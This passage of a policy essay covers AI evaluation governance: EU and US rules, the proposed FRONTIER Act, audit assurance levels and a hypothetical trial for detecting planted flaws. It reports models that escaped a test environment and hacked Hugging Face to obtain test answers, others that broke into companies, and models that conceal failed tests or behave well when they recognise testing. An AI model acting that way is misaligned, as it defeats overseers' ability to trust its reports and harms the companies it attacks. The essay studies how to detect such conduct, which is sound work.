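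Under the AI Act, companies can rely on a code of practice until there is a *harmonised standard*, a European standard written at the Commission's request. Authorities must presume that a company following such a standard complies with the obligations it covers. When the Code came out in July 2025, no harmonised standard covered general-purpose models. European standards bodies had been working since 2023 on standards for a different category, high-risk AI systems such as software for choosing job applicants.

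The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model and order a company to withdraw it from the market. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models could matter most for choosing methods, because if the Commission published how its experts tested a model and what they found, other companies would have an example of what it accepts.

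### Secret tests in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks before release. Companies can choose whether to take part, and the examination can last up to a month (PBS News, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). The National Security Agency runs the scheme's classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). These measure how good a model is at hacking and help decide which models qualify for the review.

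Of the rules in the table, only the order has government agencies choose a test. Secrecy keeps the test's questions out of models' training data but, as with the missile tests, also stops outsiders from checking whether a high score predicts successful attacks on real systems.

The order also states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) nevertheless praises the plan for a government benchmark because a compulsory system would need one. An article in Just Security also supports the benchmark but argues that the order's main flaw is that participation is voluntary, so a reckless developer can decline.

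Companies may have less choice than the order suggests. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the scheme has become "voluntary" in name only. Later in June, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. That might make companies hesitate to refuse a review.

The detailed rules are hard to judge because the White House kept them private. It finalised them in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). They were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which models they covered or who could read them.

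CAISI has no power to decide which evaluations companies must use, though it might seem a natural body to choose methods. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes its technical expertise and its agreements to test models before release for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Those agreements are voluntary. The centre has since changed its name, and its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

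The centre's independence is also in doubt. A June letter from Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter* (2026), cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. If the centre endorsed a method, people might suspect the endorsement was partly political.

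Federal agencies face a more demanding rule when they use AI themselves. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a 2025 White House memo that requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions before using it and to monitor it afterwards, but lets them choose the method. Ho and colleagues recommend combining pilot projects, randomised trials and regular measurement, because benchmarks leave out how people use a system. Their advice suits a tool with a defined job, such as processing benefit claims, better than a general-purpose model that millions of people use in different ways.

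### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to disclose their safety work. California requires a company to publish a framework on how it assesses catastrophic risks, and to summarise those assessments when it releases a new model. A company can comply by honestly describing a weak evaluation. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Illinois legislators went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits.

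In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national system of *independent verification organisations*. CAISI's director would have licensed these verifiers under the first draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

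The bill would require two kinds of outside check. Each year, an auditor would examine whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

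The bill doesn't specify how verifiers should test models. An organisation applying for a licence would propose its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", and panels of experts could advise the Under Secretary on whether to approve them. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, likes this flexibility because competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law.

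To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the applicant's plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. Nobody has shown that current evaluations can ensure this. The Under Secretary would therefore have to either refuse every applicant or accept much weaker evidence than the wording suggests.

Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would therefore also have to weigh benefits against risk, which testing alone cannot settle. Two verifiers could agree on the chance of a disaster but disagree about how much a medical breakthrough is worth.

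A verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. Fathom sees the second rule as a way to hold verifiers to their results in the field, but it would work slowly if officials waited for accidents. Suppose that a verifier assesses ten models a year, that one in 50 is dangerous, and that one in ten of the dangerous models causes visible harm. Even if the verifier misses every dangerous model, the expected number of visible failures is

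10 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.02 a year

That is one every 50 years. The Under Secretary could learn more quickly by ordering extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which the bill also allows. An independent second assessment of the same model would give officials some evidence of reliability.

The bill also protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over disasters involving models they assessed. The main exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection could encourage cautious organisations to enter the field, because a single lawsuit might otherwise bankrupt them. But it removes one reason to spend money on checking whether a method works.

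The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend the development or use of a model that the Secretary found to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to apply any relevant evaluation methods that the department had published, but could act even if it had published none. Acting without published methods makes sense in an emergency, when waiting for an agreed test could be dangerous, but it gives companies little way to know in advance what evidence would count.

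*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does too little to set up the office that would run this system. It also notes that the bill would stop states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. A weak federal office could leave a gap that states were not allowed to fill.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee was still considering the bill on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight of AI companies after November's elections (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026), but more hearings would not necessarily lead to a law.

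### Too little time, access and money

All these plans need people who can evaluate frontier models, and those people are already struggling to keep up. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, an Axios article, reports that some testers say they now have only days to study a model before release, when they used to have weeks. The European Code's 20 business days would be a large improvement. Several testers may also have to share one connection to a model, with limited usage, so they cannot run large tests in time.

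Good tests are becoming more expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about these flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with buyers such as the Russian and North Korean governments. Forty flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone tested a model. If a model exploited 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 35% to 65%.

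Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, traced many of these problems to the companies' control over access. Because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, he said, "you have to stay on their good side". A law could give evaluators a right to access, which is a strong argument for legislation even while methods are immature. Access shortly before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests.

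Lawmakers have allowed for a shortage of evaluators. Under the European Code, a company that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot find a qualified outside evaluator may proceed without one if it takes the extra uncertainty into account. The FRONTIER Act's deadline for hiring a verifier would not start until the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a new client, and government auditors would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers. These provisions avoid requiring companies to hire evaluators who aren't available, but outside checks could be missing when the field is busiest.

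### Whether to require audits now

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that a legal requirement for independent assessment would create the missing profession. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for such a law, and Hadfield studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. They argue that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the expertise, but that no system requires and pays for independent work. Steady demand would attract engineers and auditors. Insurers, which currently have no trusted outside assessment to base prices on, could follow.

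They point to incidents that became public in July 2026. OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three other companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed at the time. The public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

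Nuclear inspection gives the argument some support, because the American industry built its testing programme after regulators demanded proof that inspectors could find cracks. But that demand rewarded people for finding cracks. If a law requires only an audit, companies may prefer an auditor who is quick, cheap and unlikely to find anything. Insurers might favour more thorough auditors, because they would lose money if they relied on assessments that missed serious risks.

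*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change how employers behaved. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. Many politicians want compulsory audits anyway. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

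An imperfect audit can be useful, depending on how people respond to it. Suppose ten models in 100 are dangerous and an audit catches five of them. If nothing else changes, the audit halves the number of dangerous models that reach the public. But if officials trust the audit so much that they drop another check that would have caught six, the number of dangerous models that reach the public will rise.

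The case for acting now is strongest for audits that do not depend on unproven tests. An auditor can check whether a company ran the evaluations it promised, gave its testers enough time and reported its incidents. Anthropic found the three break-ins by reviewing its records, and an outsider with access to those records could have looked for them too. It is much harder to judge whether a new model would try to deceive its developer. An auditor who certifies that a model would not do so needs evidence that the audit method can detect models that would, and a licence alone would not provide that evidence.

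## How a consensus process for AI evaluation could be built

Before anyone relies on an AI evaluation for a safety decision, someone should test the evaluation, and someone without a stake in the result should judge how well it did. Since 2025, researchers and policy specialists have published several plans for organising this work. The plans describe the institutions in more detail than the experiments.

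### Proposals for new institutions

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from fields such as medicine and car safety. Evaluators should measure what matters in real use, keep refining their measurements, and have permanent institutions to support them. For example, a benchmark might show that a model writes working code, while monitoring after release shows that people often misunderstand and misapply it. Evaluators could then add a test of how readable the code is. Repeating this process would gradually show which pre-release tests predict real problems.

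The process works best for common, visible problems. Evaluators would learn little from it about rare disasters, just as failure-free flights reveal little about very rare faults. Weidinger and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, want experts to agree on what to measure and how. They cite the FDA and the American road safety agency as successful institutions, but do not propose a body to make those decisions for AI.

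*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy website that gives its authors' own views, also leaves open who would decide. It recommends five steps:

1. Balance standard tests with versions for different languages, cultures and uses.
2. Test AI systems throughout their lives, not only before release.
3. Train enough qualified examiners, and find ways to explain results to different audiences.
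4. Adapt tests to the technology and to each organisation's role, such as building a model or using someone else's.
5. Develop evaluations through an efficient process that people trust, with contributions from industry, government, universities and civil society.

The roadmap reports an emerging consensus that current evaluations fall short, but experts who agree on this can still disagree about every method. The fifth step lists who should take part but gives no rule for settling their disagreements. ISO committees can vote, and the evaluators in an earthquake study must justify their choices to a review panel. An AI process would need a similar mechanism.

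Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, are more specific. They argue that a method's credibility should depend on evidence of what it can assess and under which conditions, and not only on "widespread use, or professional acceptance". They divide the work among four kinds of organisation:

- *Validation institutions*, such as university laboratories or NIST, test the methods and share their materials and findings.
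- A standards body sets minimum requirements and adds to them as methods improve.
- Verifiers justify the methods they use, and say so when no reliable method exists for a question.
- An oversight body, which carries out no evaluations itself, checks those justifications and can withdraw a verifier's status.

Under this plan, no organisation would both sell a method and decide whether it works. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that much of the necessary structure does not exist yet. In September 2026 California nevertheless passed SB 813, which lets organisations earn official status as verifiers by demonstrating expertise, independence and "documented methods", although a verifier can document a method thoroughly without knowing how many dangerous models it misses.

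### Levels of audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance so that people can tell how much confidence to place in an audit. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their view as of January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing the model from outside | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
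| 2 | Months, with some internal access, documents and staff interviews | Long-running concealment and problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to models and records | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous, with several teams and checks on computer hardware | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

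Under the proposal, a level 1 audit would be the minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 would be a near-term goal for the leading companies. Experts would have to agree on the access, time and independence that each level requires. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, would set standards, inspect audits and revoke accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

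The levels rank audits by access and effort, on the assumption that more of both justifies more confidence. That assumption is clearly right for some problems, since auditors who can only send questions to a model cannot discover that the company has secretly trained another one. But for flaws hidden inside a model, nobody has measured how much detection improves from one level to the next, and deeper access did not consistently help in the sandbagging game. Researchers could apply McDermid's test for software standards here by giving some teams level 1 access and others level 2 access to the same flawed models, then checking whether the second group finds more flaws.

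Brundage and colleagues also suggest having a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions. Both checks would measure the reliability of audits but not their validity.

### An illustrative trial

The following example is a hypothetical trial of a method for finding one hidden flaw. The flawed models do programming work and conceal failed tests when they report to the user.

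1. A validation institution trains copies of several models to have the flaw. It gives other copies similar training on honest reports, so that auditors cannot pick out the flawed models just by noticing signs of recent training.
2. The institution checks that the flawed models conceal failures and that the clean ones do not.
3. It publishes the scoring rules and locks away the list of flawed models.
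4. Three teams separately apply the same written method to every model. They do not know how many models are flawed, so they cannot work by elimination.
5. Each team gives one verdict on each model and describes any flaw it reports.
6. Judges who do not know which team wrote a description decide whether it matches the planted flaw. A vague answer, such as "the model tries to please users", does not count.

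The institution might start with a pilot of 10 flawed models and 20 clean ones, the same ratio as in Appendix VIII. Suppose a team detects 8 of the 10 flaws and makes false calls on 2 of the 20 clean models. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the method might miss more than half of such flaws or hardly any. The interval for its false call rate runs from about 1% to 32%. The institution could use a pilot this small to find confusing instructions, but not to justify approving the method.

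To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 90%, a team needs a result that would happen no more than 5% of the time if the rate were only 90%. The chance of detecting *n* flaws in a row at that rate is 0.9^*n*. This is 5.2% for 28 flaws and 4.7% for 29, so the team must find 29 out of 29. The same reasoning gives the number of clean models needed to limit false calls.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Models needed if the team makes no errors | Models needed if it makes one error |
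|---|---|---|
| Detection rate above 80% | 14 flawed | 22 flawed |
| Detection rate above 90% | 29 flawed | 46 flawed |
| False call rate below 5% | 59 clean | 93 clean |
| False call rate below 1% | 299 clean | 473 clean |

The organisers must choose the number of models and the permitted errors in advance. Otherwise they could keep adding models until the result looked good.

A trial with 29 flawed models and 59 clean ones would be hard to pass. A method that detects 95% of flaws would find all 29 only 23% of the time, so the trial would usually reject a good method. The organisers might prefer to show a detection rate above 80% and allow one miss in 22. The same method would pass that trial about 70% of the time. The evidence would be weaker, but the organisers would be less likely to reject a good method.

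Adding teams does not reduce the number of models needed. Three teams examining 29 flawed models would produce 87 results, but these would not be independent, because some flaws are probably hard for everyone to find. The extra teams would show whether the method gives consistent results when different people use it. The trial would also cover only one flaw. If the organisers planted it using four training methods and wanted to show a 90% detection rate for each, they would need 116 flawed models.

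The work could take a lot of time. In the first stage of the sandbagging game, auditors had 32 hours per model. At that rate, each team would need 2,816 hours to examine 88 models, or about a year and a half of one person's full-time work. AI auditors could be much faster, but the results would then apply to the AI auditors and not to people using the same method.

### Choosing the judges

The trial's judges should not include the models' developer, anyone who sells the method, or officials who have already endorsed it. Brundage and colleagues want people from outside both the AI and auditing industries to hold many of the board seats at their proposed oversight body. They would also let several governments appoint and remove board members.

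Money could still influence the result. Kalkar and colleagues point to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, from which a separate administrator would choose and pay the verifiers. The same fund could pay for trials of methods, so no company would choose who tested its preferred method.

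The judges could report how many flaws a method found, but they should not decide alone whether that was enough, because a hospital and a games company might reasonably want different detection rates. People outside AI research can also help define the flaw, for example by helping decide whether a model that leaves out a failed test is concealing it if the user asked for a one-line summary. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that treating AI evaluation as a social science measurement problem would let people with different perspectives join such debates.

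*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines the three joint exercises run by government institutes and records whether each institute had authority over the design and whether it ran the models. Organisers of a trial could publish the same information about each participant, since a list of participants does not show who had influence.

### Planted and natural flaws

A method that finds planted flaws might fail on flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show why this is a serious concern in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched how often the models within each group displayed the quirk, then applied four tools for finding hidden traits in a model's internal activity.

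The tools' success varied greatly with the training method. In the most realistic method, the researchers mixed examples of the quirk into the model's original training data instead of adding a separate round of training at the end. This often made the quirk harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues concluded that current models with planted traits may be poor substitutes for models with naturally occurring ones.

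Unrealistic training can also make detection harder, which can make a good method look bad. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, and found that the training had damaged their ordinary conversation and made their written reasoning unnatural. Among 19 models from the study of quirks, a tool that translates internal activity into words worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original model.

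Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model displays the planted trait, keeps its general abilities and otherwise produces natural output. They also found that blending a trained model with its original version helped preserve its abilities. A validation institution could use these checks, plant each flaw in several ways and report the results separately. It could also save copies of models in which developers found natural flaws, much as Appendix VIII requires some cracks from real plants.

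These measures would make the trial more realistic but would not prove that it was realistic enough. Known natural flaws are probably easier to find than those still hidden. A poor result would still be useful, because the method's supporters would have to explain why it should do better on natural flaws.

### Temporary and limited approval

AI models may change faster than anyone can test the methods for evaluating them. An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). Changes in AI can disrupt even a single experiment. METR tried to follow up its randomised trial of whether AI tools made programmers faster. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to risk having to do their usual tasks without AI.

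The best reply is that the trial tests a method, which may remain useful longer than any one model. An institution that has already prepared its training data and scoring rules could repeat the trial on each new generation of models. AI could also speed up the research, and Planned Obsolescence suggests that scientific consensus might form faster as a result.

Approval of a method should still expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to a model. An oversight body could likewise require a new trial of each method after a year or when developers release a very different kind of model, whichever comes first.

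The repeat trial could be smaller. As with the 8-of-10 test for pipe inspectors, ten flawed models would be enough to reveal a large drop in the detection rate, but not to confirm that the rate is still above 90%.

Evaluators might also perform better in a trial than in their daily work. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding test cases among ordinary ones, as some forensic laboratories do. But an evaluator who received six flawed models a year would take almost five years to examine 29, and by then the early results would be out of date. Combining results from several organisations that use the same method would be quicker, but it would measure their average performance and could hide a weak evaluator.

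Approval should also be limited to a context of use. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) compares what someone claims with what they tested. Its example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the paper, a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer such questions, but not the claim that it can reason generally at graduate level. Similarly, success in the illustrative trial might justify using the method to look for concealed test failures in programming models, but it would not justify using it to certify that a model was honest.

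### Models that recognise the trial

A flawed model may behave well if it can tell that someone is testing it. The organisers could include this problem in the trial by training some of the flawed models to report honestly whenever a situation looks artificial. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly argue that planted models should resist direct questioning, because a model that freely confesses is very easy to catch and poorly imitates one that hides its aims.

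The organisers should report these results separately. Suppose a method detects 90% of ordinary flawed models and 30% of those that hide the flaw during tests. If the trial has equal numbers of each, the overall detection rate is 60%, which describes neither group. A regulator who expects new models to recognise tests should rely on the 30% figure.

This only partly answers the objection, because a frontier model may notice clues that the organisers never thought of. Evaluators therefore also need evidence that does not depend on a convincing test, such as records of what the model did in ordinary use.

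### Secret tests and public methods

Publishing a method or its test questions lets outsiders find mistakes but also lets developers train their models to pass. Evaluators could reduce this tradeoff by publishing the general method, its error rates and the scoring rules, while keeping the current test questions and flawed models private. After each trial, they could release some of the private material and replace it.

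Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on the tests without the auditor's consent. Auditors could run the tests in a secure environment where the company cannot watch. They could also plant distinctive text, called *canaries*, in the test material and check later whether a model has learned it. A developer could remove the canaries before training, so a model that hasn't learned them may still have seen the tests. A second institution should have access to the secret material to check it independently for errors.

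Evaluators could publish much more without revealing secret questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as a setting used to generate the answers. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

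### Standardising early or late

A standard written too early could entrench a weak method, because companies would build their procedures around it and auditors would train people to use it. But until there is a standard, researchers may produce results that nobody can compare.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on the inner workings of neural networks. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of how the same kind of network performed a task. A third study found that both were partly correct, but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues accept that a new field benefits from freedom to explore, but think theirs now has enough experience to begin writing guidelines. They want these to be minimal and open to revision, and warn against adopting or trusting an auditing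 system before testing it in practice.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly suggests that institutions could turn some of its guidelines, such as registering a study's plan in advance, into formal requirements as the field matures. It cites as precedent a set of guidelines on openness in scientific research, which a committee proposed in 2015 and others revised over ten years of use in thousands of journals.

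*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* suggests a faster route for agreeing on which AI abilities are early signs of danger. Companies could reach an initial consensus through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and standards organisations could then bring in other people and improve it. But this would let the companies choose the starting point, and outsiders would have to argue against a text the industry was already using.

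Experts could avoid part of the dilemma by agreeing now on terms, on what evaluators must report and on how to run a blind trial, then waiting for results before requiring a particular method or pass mark. Toxicologists worked in roughly this order, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. If the rules for trials turned out to be poor, experts could revise them without having forced every developer to use a bad test.

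A trial of a new assurance process does not always measure how well the process works. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) applied their own process to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the process. The researchers found early signs that it was usable and could identify problems, and they called for larger and longer studies. Neither system had a known set of planted problems, so the study could not measure what share of problems the process finds.

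Standards need the same scrutiny. A report published by NIST (2026) gives examples of how to evaluate the impact of AI standards. A committee could include an evaluation plan in the standard, specifying what data to collect, who will analyse them and when each requirement expires. A requirement that the data did not support by its expiry date would lapse unless the committee made a new case for it.
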